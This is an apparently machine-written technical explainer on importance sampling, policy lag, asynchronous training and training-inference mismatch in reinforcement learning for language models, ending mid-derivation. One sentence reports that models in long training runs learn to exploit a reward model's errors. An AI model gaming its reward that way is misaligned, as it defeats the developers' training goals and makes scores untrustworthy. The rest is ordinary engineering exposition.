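# Off-policy data and importance-sampling variance in reinforcement learning for language models

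## What are policy gradients and importance sampling?

Reinforcement learning methods train a system by trial and error. The system acts, a grader scores the result, and an update makes the better-scoring actions more likely. Developers use these methods late in the training of large language models to improve mathematics, programming, conversation and multi-step work with software tools. In each round, the model writes a batch of responses (rollouts), and the training software then uses them to adjust the model's weights.

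The model that generates a rollout is rarely exactly the same as the model being updated. The parameters have often changed by the time the rollout is used for an update, and the data are then off-policy, meaning that a slightly different model generated them. Importance sampling, a technique from statistics, corrects for the difference by weighting each sample. Researchers disagree about how well the correction works on responses thousands of tokens long, and about what should replace it where it fails.

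### Tokens, policies and rewards

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prefix (the prompt and every token so far), it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the prefix and repeats until it draws an end marker or reaches a length limit. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model is therefore a policy whose situations are prefixes and whose actions are tokens.

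Write x for the prompt, y for a response of T tokens, yₜ for the token at position t, hₜ for the prefix before it, and π for the model. The probability of the whole response is the product of its token probabilities:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | h₁) × π(y₂ | h₂) × … × π(y_T | h_T)

We can also treat the whole response as one action, which fits the usual form of the reward, a single number R(y) for the finished text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes both views and notes that practitioners mix them.

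The reward comes from one of two sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences. Its score is the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program computes the reward by comparing a final answer with the known solution or running code against a set of tests. DeepSeek used both for its reasoning model R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the team did not use reward models for reasoning tasks because models in long training runs learn to exploit a reward model's errors. For general requests, it trained one reward model on 66,000 preference pairs for helpfulness and another on 106,000 labelled prompts for safety.

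All this happens in post-training, which follows pretraining on large amounts of web text. The recipe that became standard around the release of ChatGPT began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates about 10,000 example answers. The next steps were to train a reward model and run reinforcement learning against it. Later recipes added more rounds and a growing share of verifiable rewards. DeepSeek's experimental R1-Zero skipped supervised fine-tuning, and its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during reinforcement learning.

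The compute used for reinforcement learning has also grown relative to pretraining. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning took about 5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining for R1, in January 2025, and more than 1.7 times as many for Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from October 2026. Much of that time goes into generating rollouts, which is a strong reason to reuse them.

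### The REINFORCE gradient

The aim of training is to raise the expected reward, which for a given prompt is

J = Σ π(y | x) R(y)

where the sum runs over all possible responses. The training software needs the gradient of J, written ∇J: the direction in which a small change to the model's weights raises J fastest. The reward of a given response does not depend on the weights, so only the probabilities change:

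∇J = Σ ∇π(y | x) R(y)

Nobody can evaluate this sum, because the number of possible responses is astronomically large. A rule from calculus helps. Since the derivative of log π is ∇π divided by π, one can replace ∇π with π ∇log π, and the sum becomes an average over responses that the model itself writes:

∇J = Σ π(y | x) R(y) ∇log π(y | x) = E_π[ R(y) ∇log π(y | x) ]

Here E_π means the average over responses drawn from π. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, which gives the form that training code uses:

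∇J = E_π[ R(y) Σₜ ∇log π(yₜ | hₜ) ]

In practice the software samples responses, scores them, and raises the probability of every token in a response in proportion to that response's reward. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named this class of methods REINFORCE and proved that, with a uniform learning rate, the average update points exactly along the gradient. He also covered episodes of many steps with a single reward at the end, as in language-model training.

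When the data come from π itself, treating the response as one action or as T actions gives the same gradient, because both views lead to the same sum of log-probabilities, as the blog post *Sequence-level vs. Token-level Importance Sampling in RL for LLMs* explains. The gradients differ only when the data are off-policy.

In a minimal example, the response is a single token, A or B, and one adjustable weight z sets the probability of A through the logistic function, π(A) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). At z = 0 both tokens have probability 0.5, and the derivative of log π with respect to z is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. The reward is 1 for A and 0 for B. Sampling A gives a gradient estimate of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and sampling B gives 0 × (−0.5) = 0. Since the tokens are equally likely, the estimates average 0.25, which is the true gradient, although no single sample gives that value.

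An estimator is a rule for guessing an unknown quantity from random samples. Here the quantity is the gradient and the samples are rollouts. The estimator's bias is the difference between its average over all possible samples and the true value. Its variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average. The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias. Averaging over n independent responses divides the variance by n but does not change the bias. In the example, the bias is zero and the variance for one sample is 0.25², or 0.0625, so the typical error is 0.25, as large as the gradient itself.

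### Baselines and advantages

Suppose the grader adds 10 points to every score, so that A earns 11 and B earns 10. A is still better than B by one point, and the true gradient is still 0.25. But the estimates become 11 × 0.5 = 5.5 and 10 × (−0.5) = −5. They still average 0.25, but each is now far from that value, and the variance has risen from 0.0625 to about 27.6.

The remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the reward. With b = 10.5, token A gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and token B gives (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25, so the variance disappears. A real model has far too many possible responses for a perfect result like this, but the principle carries over. Subtracting b adds no bias because

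E_π[ b ∇log π(y | x) ] = b Σ ∇π(y | x) = 0

The probabilities always sum to 1, so their changes sum to 0. The argument holds only if b is independent of the sampled response, a condition that Williams included in the definition of REINFORCE.

The subtraction gives an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average from the same situation. For a single token, the exact advantage is the expected reward after choosing that token minus the expected reward from the prefix alone. The update raises the token's probability if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative.

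Methods differ mainly in where they get the baseline. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), for years the usual algorithm in RLHF, trains a second network to predict the expected reward at every token. That network is typically about as large as the model in training, and it is hard to make accurate when the only reward arrives at the last token. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without it. For each prompt the model writes a group of G responses, and the group's mean reward serves as the baseline:

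Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token in response i receives the same advantage Aᵢ. If 4 responses in a group of 16 (the size DeepSeek used for R1) are correct and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct response then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the prompt contributes nothing to this part of the update.

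The group mean slightly breaks the independence condition because it includes the reward of the response being scored. Before the division by the standard deviation, this only multiplies the average gradient by (G − 1)/G, or 15/16 for a group of 16, and leaves its direction unchanged. A variant called RLOO avoids this by averaging only the other responses' rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect. With 1 correct response in 16, it raises that response's advantage to about +3.87, so prompts that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves count for more than their differences in reward would justify. Lambert notes that some researchers omit the division for this reason, although doing so weakens the signal from hard problems with a single success.

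### The importance-sampling identity

Everything so far assumes that π wrote the responses. Suppose instead that they come from another policy, μ. In the usual vocabulary μ is the behaviour policy, which generated the data, and π is the target policy, the one now being updated. Let f(y) be any quantity whose average under π is of interest, such as the reward or the gradient term above. Multiplying and dividing by μ(y) gives

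E_π[ f(y) ] = Σ π(y) f(y) = Σ μ(y) × (π(y)/μ(y)) × f(y) = E_μ[ (π(y)/μ(y)) f(y) ]

The importance-sampling identity lets us estimate the average of f(y) under π using samples from the behaviour policy μ. We multiply each sampled f(y) by the ratio π(y)/μ(y), then take the ordinary average. Responses that are more likely under π than under μ are too rare in the data, and a ratio above 1 corrects for this. Owen (2018) proves in *Monte Carlo* that the estimate is unbiased, provided that μ gives some probability to every outcome for which π(y)f(y) is not zero. This condition is needed because weighting cannot account for responses that μ could never produce.

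In the earlier two-token example, the behaviour policy gave A and B a probability of 0.5 each. An update has since moved the target policy to 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B.

| Token | μ | π | Ratio π/μ | μ × ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.1 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

The last column reproduces π, so the weighted average under μ equals the expectation under π for any f. If A earns 1 and B earns 0, the expected reward under π is 0.55. In 1,000 rollouts from μ, about 500 will be A, so the unweighted average reward will be about 0.5. This is 0.05 too low, and more rollouts from μ would not correct the error. Weighting each A by 1.1 gives an average of about 500 × 1.1 / 1,000 = 0.55.

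The correction removes a bias, but it also changes the variance. A reward sampled directly from π would have a variance of 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475, while the weighted reward, which is either 1.1 or 0, has a variance of 0.3025. The correction can also lower the variance. If B were the token that earned the reward, the weighted reward would have a variance of 0.2025, compared with the same 0.2475 for direct sampling. Statisticians developed importance sampling to reduce variance, and they choose μ so that it draws the most informative outcomes more often. In reinforcement learning, μ is whatever model generated the data, and nobody chooses it to reduce variance.

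The ratios average 1 under μ, and here their variance is only 0.01. The estimate becomes unreliable where μ is close to zero. If μ gives a token a probability of 0.001 and π gives it 0.1, the ratio is 100. The token appears about once in 1,000 samples, and that one sample makes up about a tenth of the total weight. If the token doesn't appear, the estimate misses its contribution.

For a one-token response, the identity turns the REINFORCE gradient into a form that works on off-policy data:

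∇J = E_μ[ (π(y)/μ(y)) A ∇log π(y) ]

The exact importance weight for a response is the product of all its token ratios, and the variance of that product can grow exponentially with the response's length. Commonly used algorithms avoid using this product.

### The clipped objective of PPO and GRPO

PPO came out of robotics simulations and video games, before anyone applied it to language models. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to take several passes over each batch of data instead of one. Repeating the plain policy-gradient step on the same data often produced destructively large changes to the policy, so they proposed to maximise a different objective:

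L = E_μ[ min( ρₜ Aₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aₜ ) ]

The token ratio ρₜ = π(yₜ | hₜ)/μ(yₜ | hₜ) is the current model's probability of the token divided by the token's probability when the data were generated. The papers usually write μ as π_old. Aₜ is the estimated advantage, and E_μ is an average over the tokens in the batch. The clip function returns ρₜ unchanged when it lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and the nearer limit otherwise. Schulman and colleagues suggested ε = 0.2, which puts the limits at 0.8 and 1.2. The min takes the smaller of the two products.

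The gradient of ρₜAₜ is ρₜAₜ∇log π(yₜ | hₜ), which is the REINFORCE expression multiplied by an importance weight for one token. At the first update on fresh data, π equals μ, so every ratio is 1 and the step is a plain policy-gradient step. As π moves away from μ, ratios can move outside the limits. A ratio of 1.1 is still within them and is left unchanged. At a ratio of 1.3 with an advantage of +1, the min selects 1.2, a constant, so the token stops contributing to the gradient. At the same ratio with an advantage of −1, the min selects −1.3 over −1.2, so the update continues to push the token's probability down.

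GRPO keeps this core and adds the averages over the group:

L = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ { min( ρᵢₜ Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) − β KL }

The outer sum runs over the G responses to a prompt, and |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in response i. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from a fixed reference model, usually a copy saved before reinforcement learning began. The coefficient β sets the strength of the KL penalty, which many recent reasoning runs omit.

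Papers that share this formula use quite different settings. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, β = 0.04 and a single update for each batch of rollouts, so in principle the ratios stayed at 1. For R1, DeepSeek set β to 0.001 and, in the first stage of reinforcement learning, ε to 10, a very loose limit. *DeepSeek-R1* also writes one ratio for the whole response, π(y | x)/μ(y | x), where *DeepSeekMath* has one per token, although its comments on the choice of ε refer to tokens. Each round of generation in the R1 run produced 8,192 responses, which were split into 16 mini-batches and used one after another. By the last mini-batch, the model had been updated 15 times since generating the responses.

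## Why does generating first and updating afterwards make the data off-policy?

Each update changes the model, so responses saved for later updates come from an earlier version of it. Policy lag is the number of weight updates between generating a response and training on it. In the R1 run, it rose from 0 for the first mini-batch to 15 for the last. Many newer systems generate and train at the same time, which adds more lag. Even at a lag of 0, μ and π usually differ slightly, because the software that generates responses and the software that trains the model compute different probabilities from the same weights.

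### One batch, several updates

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model on batches of 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 responses. Each update used 1,024 responses, so the largest batch lasted for eight updates. If version 0 is the model at the start, that batch goes through these steps:

1. The inference software loads version 0 and generates all 8,192 responses.
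2. The grader scores them, and the training software divides them into eight mini-batches.
3. The training software computes a gradient from mini-batch 1 with version 0, and the update produces version 1.
4. It computes a gradient from mini-batch 2 with version 1, and continues in this way until mini-batch 8 turns version 7 into version 8.
5. The inference software loads version 8 and generates the next batch.

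| Mini-batch | Version that generated it (μ) | Version being updated (π) | Policy lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

The average lag is 3.5, and only the first 1,024 responses have a lag of 0. Lag is a count of updates and doesn't measure how far the policy has moved. Seven updates at a low learning rate can change the token probabilities less than one update at a high rate.

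Generating 1,024 responses at a time would keep the lag at 0 but use the hardware inefficiently. A model generates a response one token at a time, so adding processors does little to make a single response finish sooner. Extra processors help mainly by generating more responses at once, and each one is efficient only when it handles many in parallel. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo et al., 2025) measured this with a 7-billion-parameter model on one H100 GPU. Tokens per second grew almost in proportion to the number of parallel responses, up to about 128 responses. If 128 processors share 1,024 responses, each handles only eight, compared with 64 when they share 8,192.

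Training software can also go through the same responses more than once, as PPO was designed to do. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026) describes a setting in TRL, a popular post-training library, that reuses one set of responses for several updates, which spreads the work of generating them. In the example above, a second pass over the batch would start at a lag of 8 and end at 15.

A second pass also differs from the first in more than its lag, because the model has already trained on each response. During the first pass, only updates on other responses have changed a response's token probabilities. The update on the response itself tends to raise those probabilities if its advantage is positive and lower them if it is negative, so in the second pass the ratios tend to differ from 1 in a direction that depends on the reward.

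### Why engineers don't wait for the last response

In the timeline above, generation and training take turns. Hugging Face estimated how long generation takes for 64 prompts with eight responses each. A 32-billion-parameter model on one H100 produces about 1,200 tokens per second in total. At 2,000 tokens per response, the batch takes about 14 minutes. At 32,000 tokens per response, it takes 3.7 hours, or about 28 minutes on eight H100s. *FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement that generation takes about 80% of the time in systems that alternate between the two stages.

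These estimates assume that all responses are equally long. In practice, a few are much longer than the rest, and responses to a single prompt can range from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. Suppose a processor generates 64 responses in parallel, adding one token to each unfinished response at every step. If 63 of them end after 2,000 tokens and the last continues to 32,000, the processor spends 30,000 of its 32,000 steps on one response. Those steps take nearly as long as steps with all 64 responses, so the number of tokens produced per second falls almost in proportion to the number of unfinished responses. *Importance Sampling Done Right with Off-Policy Data in Fully-Utilized LLM RL Systems* (Tong, Li and Sheng, 2026) reports that hardware use typically falls below 30% when only the longest responses remain.

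The training processors are also idle during this time. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a training system for large models, notes that taking turns wastes hardware on both sides, because the trainer waits for the slowest rollout and the inference software then waits for the update. Agent tasks make the slowest rollouts even longer, since a rollout can involve anything from a quick tool call to hours of work.

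Asynchronous training avoids the wait by running generation and training on separate groups of processors. One group generates responses continuously and puts the finished ones in a buffer. The other group, the trainer, takes responses from the buffer, updates the model and sends the new weights back. By the time the trainer uses a response, it has usually updated the model since that response was generated, so the data are off-policy even if it uses each response only once.

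How large the lag becomes depends on the relative speed of the two groups. Piché and colleagues give the maximum lag for their system as

maximum lag = ⌈ t_gen / t_train ⌉

where t_gen is the time needed for the longest response, t_train is the time for one update, and the brackets mean rounding up. If the longest response takes 20 minutes and an update takes 2.5 minutes, the trainer can make eight updates before that response is finished. Longer responses therefore increase the lag unless updates also become slower.

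Engineers can limit the lag by restricting the buffer's size or discarding rollouts that are too old. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes labelling every rollout with the model version that generated it and allowing an age of at most one training step. But *Is Frontier Asynchronous RL Solved?* (2026) points out that a limit below the lag the system would reach on its own brings back some of the waiting, because the trainer repeatedly runs out of data and stalls. In its tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, a maximum lag of 4 gave nearly the full speed-up for short responses but much less for long ones.

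The gain in speed has a price in learning. Piché and colleagues write the speed of learning as a product:

reward gained per hour = reward gained per response × responses per hour

Making more updates from each batch raises the second factor, but stale responses eventually lower the first. In their runs with alternating stages and 1,024 responses per update, 8 and 16 updates per batch gave the same reward per response. With 32, learning became slower and less stable, and with 64 the run diverged.

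Most developers who describe their systems have accepted this trade-off. In March 2026, Hugging Face called asynchronous training the dominant approach for post-training at scale, but its survey of 16 open-source libraries can't show how common the approach is because it selected libraries built around asynchronous training. Hugging Face's own library, TRL, still alternated between generating and updating at the time. Developers' own reports are better evidence. *Is Frontier Asynchronous RL Solved?* names eight models trained asynchronously, including DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5, GLM-5 and Nemotron-3 Super, with two to three times the throughput of alternating systems. All eight come from developers that publish their weights.

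Idle processors have also become more expensive as reinforcement learning has grown. Lambert cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the share of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute used for post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026.

### New weights in the middle of a response

In an asynchronous system, some responses are still unfinished when new weights arrive. The system can finish them before loading the weights, but then the longest responses delay the new weights. PipelineRL instead changes the weights while responses are in progress. After each update, the inference software pauses briefly, loads the new weights and continues every unfinished response from the token it had reached.

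One response can therefore come from several versions of the model. Suppose the trainer makes one update in the time the inference software takes to generate 1,000 tokens of a response. If a 4,000-token response begins under version 10, the trainer will use it to update version 14.

| Tokens | Generated by | Policy lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | Version 10 | 4 |
| 1,001–2,000 | Version 11 | 3 |
| 2,001–3,000 | Version 12 | 2 |
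| 3,001–4,000 | Version 13 | 1 |

A 900-token response that finished at the same time as this one would come entirely from version 13, so all its tokens would have a lag of 1. Here the lag can vary within a response, and the early tokens of long responses are the most out of date. In the earlier example with eight mini-batches, all tokens in a mini-batch have the same lag, and the lag grows from one mini-batch to the next.

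Piché and colleagues tested how far such mixed responses are from on-policy data. They saved a copy of a 7-billion-parameter model after every update. They then generated responses of up to 2,048 tokens, switching to the next copy about every 64 tokens, with a lag of up to 32 updates. The resulting token distributions stayed close to those of the newest copy. Responses generated entirely by an old copy diverged more, and the gap grew with the lag. This is expected because most tokens in a mixed response come from newer copies. The test did not cover responses of tens of thousands of tokens.

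In full training runs, PipelineRL's largest lag exceeded 50,000 responses, or about 49 updates of 1,024 responses each. Yet its effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted samples that a weighted batch is equivalent to, was similar to that of a run with eight updates per batch, where the lag never exceeds seven updates. The maximum lag is therefore a poor guide to how off-policy a batch is. PipelineRL reached the same reward about twice as fast as the run with 32 updates per batch, although Piché and colleagues partly estimated that run's speed from a smaller set-up.

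Other systems have adopted the method. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes it as critical for training on rollouts of many tens of thousands of tokens. A related technique, partial rollouts, also works when generation and training take turns. Moonshot used it to train Kimi k1.5, stopping all unfinished responses once there was enough data for an update and then continuing them with the new weights.

Changing weights mid-response can make μ differ from the probabilities any saved version of the model would give. To save work, the inference software keeps intermediate results for all earlier tokens in the KV cache. After the weights change, the cache still holds results from the old version, so the software computes the next token by applying new weights to old intermediate results. Recomputing the cache would solve this but take some extra time, and Piché and colleagues found that keeping the old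 cache increased the divergence only slightly.

Two responses to the same prompt may also begin under different policy versions, such as 10 and 12. These versions give different probabilities to the same first token, so no single policy μ can match both. Tong and colleagues give each response its own behaviour policy, which at every token is the version that generated that token. The importance-sampling estimate from each response is then unbiased, and so is the average of these estimates. Computing them requires the probability of each token under the version that generated it.

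### Different probabilities from the same weights

If a system generates a new batch after every update, the lag is always 0, but the data are still slightly off-policy because the training and inference software give different token probabilities for the same weights. This is called training–inference mismatch. Developers use separate software because inference programs such as vLLM and SGLang are built to add one token at a time to many responses, while training programs such as Megatron and FSDP process whole responses at once and compute gradients.

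The difference begins with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training. In bfloat16, the next number after 2 is 2.015625. Adding half that gap, 0.0078125, to 2 gives a result that rounds back to 2, and adding it again changes nothing. But adding the two small numbers to each other first gives 0.015625, and adding that to 2 gives 2.015625. Each layer of a language model computes many thousands of such sums.

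The order of additions depends on the kernels, which are small programs that each run one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor. Training and inference software often use different kernels for the same operation. Even the same program may use a different kernel, or split the work differently, when the number of responses it processes in parallel changes. The same prefix can then get slightly different probabilities depending on which other responses the processor is handling.

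Some mismatch is deliberate, because inference is faster with 8-bit numbers. Qiu and colleagues used an 8-bit format in which the next number after 2 is 2.25, and rescaled each block of weights to limit the error. Generation was about 10–20% faster than with 16-bit inference for an 8-billion-parameter model and 30–50% faster for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model (MoE). The training software still used 16-bit numbers, so μ was a lower-precision copy of π.

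MoE models can turn a tiny rounding difference into a large difference in output. In each MoE layer, a router scores a set of sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only the few with the highest scores. If two experts have nearly equal scores at the cut-off, a difference in the last digit can change which of them processes the token. This may substantially change the layer's output, and with it the inputs to every later layer.

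Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured the effect by generating responses to 2,048 mathematics problems in SGLang, about 20 million tokens, and then computing the same tokens' probabilities in Megatron with the same weights. About 10% of router decisions differed between the two programs, and 94% of tokens went through a different expert in at least one layer. The estimated KL divergence per token was 0.0015 for the MoE model and 0.00064 for a smaller model without experts. For small gaps, the divergence is about half the mean squared difference in log-probability, so these values correspond to root-mean-square differences of about 5.5% and 3.6%.

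Tokens whose probabilities differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common in the MoE model. When Ma and colleagues made the training software use the experts the inference software had chosen, the divergence fell to 0.00075, so routing accounts for most of the gap between the two models. The mismatch can also grow during training. Qiu and colleagues saw it rise steadily in their MoE runs, with both 8-bit and 16-bit inference, but not in the model without experts.

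The averages don't show rare, large differences. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared the log-probabilities from the two programs for every batch of a training run with Qwen3-1.7B, a small model without experts. The mean absolute difference was small, but for the most extreme tokens it was nearly 1.0. A difference of 1.0 in natural log-probability means one probability is about 2.7 times the other.

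The same work traces one sentence from a larger model's answer to a competition problem. The inference software generated "The problem states that there exist real numbers", always choosing the most likely token. The two programs agreed almost exactly at most positions. But at "that", the training software gave the highest probability, about 0.56, to a colon followed by a blank line. It therefore gave "that" at most 0.44, although the inference software had ranked it first.

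### What the recorded probabilities show

An algorithm can correct only for differences that appear in its token ratios, and these depend on which probability it uses for μ. Zheng and colleagues split the ratio into two factors:

π/μ = (π_old/μ) × (π/π_old)

Here π_old is the probability that the training software computes with the weights that generated the token. The first factor is the training–inference mismatch, and the second is the change caused by later updates.

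Suppose the inference software generated a token with probability 0.40. With the same weights, the training software computes 0.32, and after several updates it computes 0.36. The correct ratio is 0.36/0.40 = 0.9, which is the product of 0.32/0.40 = 0.8, from the difference in software, and 0.36/0.32 = 1.125, from the updates. Many systems leave out the first factor because they discard the inference software's probability and divide by the 0.32 recomputed in the training software. The resulting ratio of 1.125 makes the token seem more likely than when it was generated, although its probability is lower under π than under μ.

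Recomputing the old policy's probabilities with the training software can make off-policy data look on-policy. *DeepSeekMath* made one update per batch, which in principle keeps every ratio at 1. If the system recomputes the denominator, the ratio is 1 even when the inference software sampled from different probabilities, because the training software computes both the numerator and the denominator from the same weights. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* found the same problem over many updates. In a run that recomputed the probabilities, the estimated divergence between the old and new policies stayed near that of a run without mismatch for the first 700 steps, even though the reward was already falling.

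The inference software should therefore record each token's probability as it generates the token. Calculating the probability later, even in the same program, may give a different value because the kernels or the number of parallel responses may differ. Recording also removes the need to keep old versions of the model. *Motif 3* stores the probabilities with each rollout for this purpose, and Hugging Face notes that they remain valid when the weights change mid-response.

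| Source of off-policy data | Visible with the recorded probability | Visible with a recomputed probability |
|---|---|---|
| Later mini-batches | Yes | Yes, if computed before the first update |
| Repeated passes | Yes | Yes, if computed before the first pass |
| Asynchronous generation | Yes | Only if the trainer still has the version that generated the response |
| Weight changes mid-response | Yes | Only if it has every version that generated part of the response |
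| Training–inference mismatch | Yes, except for the choice of experts | No |

Later updates, mismatch or both could produce a ratio of 0.9, and separating their effects requires π_old as well as the recorded probability. The recorded probability covers only the token that the model generated. In the example sentence, the ratio for "that" would show that its probability was lower in the training software, but not that the colon had become more likely than "that".

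The inference and training software can use different experts without any sign of it in the token probabilities, even when those are recorded correctly. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Router Drift Control* with a simple case. Suppose the inference software sends a token through expert A and the training software sends it through expert B, with the same routing weight, and the two experts happen to give identical outputs for this input. All token probabilities then agree and the ratio is exactly 1. But the gradient changes expert B, which had no part in generating the token, and expert A gets no direct update from that token. Exact equality is unlikely in a real model, but the case shows that a ratio near 1 does not guarantee that both programs used the same experts. Detecting the difference requires the inference software to record its choice of experts along with the probabilities.

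## How fast does the variance grow with the length of a response?

A response's sequence weight is the product of its token ratios:

w = ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_T

The importance weight π(y)/μ(y) has an average of 1 under μ at any length, because Σ μ(y) × π(y)/μ(y) = Σ π(y) = 1. But its variance grows exponentially with the number of tokens if the two policies differ by about the same amount at every token.

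### The variance of a product

The second moment of a random quantity is the average of its square, and the variance is the second moment minus the square of the mean. The mean weight is 1, so the variance of a weight is its second moment minus 1. For a single token,

E_μ[ρ²] = Σ μ(v) × (π(v)/μ(v))² = Σ π(v)²/μ(v) = 1 + χ²

where the sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. This equation defines the chi-squared divergence χ², which is the variance of the token ratio. In the earlier example, where μ gave A and B a probability of 0.5 each and π gave them 0.55 and 0.45, the second moment is 0.5 × 1.1² + 0.5 × 0.9² = 1.01, so χ² is 0.01.

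Now suppose the response has two tokens, with these same probabilities at both positions whatever the first token is.

| Response | Probability under μ | Weight w | w² |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.25 | 1.21 | 1.4641 |
| AB | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.9801 |
| BA | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.9801 |
| BB | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.6561 |

The average weight is still 1, and the average of w² is 1.0201, which is 1.01². The two ratios are independent, and the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. For T such tokens,

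E_μ[w²] = (1 + χ²)^T

Var(w) = (1 + χ²)^T − 1

If χ² differs between positions, each position contributes its own factor of 1 + χ². Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) prove this for independent ratios in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*.

In the example, the second moment doubles about every 70 tokens. It is 1.10 at 10 tokens, 2.70 at 100 and about 21,000 at 1,000.

### Why most batches underestimate it

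At 1,000 tokens, the mean weight is 1, but a typical response has a weight of about 0.007. Each A multiplies the weight by 1.1 and each B by 0.9, so one of each multiplies it by 0.99. A response with 500 of each has a weight of 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.0066. A response needs at least 526 As to have a weight above 1.

| Number of As | Weight | Chance that μ generates at least this many |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0066 | 51% |
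| 526 | 1.2 | 5% |
| 550 | 150 | 1 in 1,150 |
| 599 | 2.8 million | about 1 in 5 billion |

Responses from π have 550 As on average. Responses with 550 or more As account for just over half of the mean weight, but only about one in 1,150 responses from μ has that many. Squaring gives large weights more influence, so about half of the second moment comes from even rarer responses, those with 599 or more As.

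In practice, a batch almost never gives an accurate estimate of the true variance. About 42% of batches of 1,000 rollouts contain no response with at least 550 As. In those batches, the average weight is about 0.49 and the second moment about 16, while the true values are 1 and 21,000. Larger batches help little. Even with 8,192 rollouts per batch, a response with at least 599 As would appear about once in 600,000 batches.

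The open-source training library verl measures the variance of the weights for whole responses with a χ² value, defined as the average squared weight minus 1 (Li, 2025, *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl*). A high value is a clear warning of high variance, but a low one may only mean that the batch contained none of the rare responses with very large weights.

### Smaller differences and longer responses

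A 10% change in a token's probability is large for a single update. If π gives A and B probabilities of 0.505 and 0.495, the ratios are 1.01 and 0.99, and χ² is 0.0001. Moving the ratios ten times closer to 1 makes χ² a hundred times smaller.

| Tokens | Second moment | Typical weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.11 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.61 |
| 100,000 | 22,000 | 0.0067 |

These values almost match those for χ² = 0.01 at a hundredth of the length. For small χ², (1 + χ²)^T is close to e^(Tχ²), so the values depend almost entirely on Tχ², the product of length and divergence. The variance is modest while Tχ² is below 1, and by Tχ² = 10 the exact weight is nearly useless.

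Published estimates of the divergence fall on both sides of that range. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its theory with a KL divergence of 0.0001 per token and a response of 4,096 tokens. For small differences, χ² is about twice the KL divergence, so Tχ² is about 0.8 and the second moment is about 2.3.

Ma and colleagues estimated a higher training–inference mismatch, at 0.00064 per token for the dense model and 0.0015 for the MoE model. Their responses averaged about 10,000 tokens. If the mismatch were the same at every token, the second moment would be about 360,000 for the dense model and about 10 trillion for the MoE model, before any policy lag. These figures are rough because the mismatch is very uneven across tokens.

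### When the divergence depends on the prefix

Real token probabilities depend on the prefix, so the ratios are not independent. Write χ²(hₜ) for the divergence after the prefix hₜ, and wₜ for the product of the first t ratios. The second moment then grows one token at a time:

E_μ[wₜ²] = E_μ[ wₜ₋₁² × (1 + χ²(hₜ)) ]

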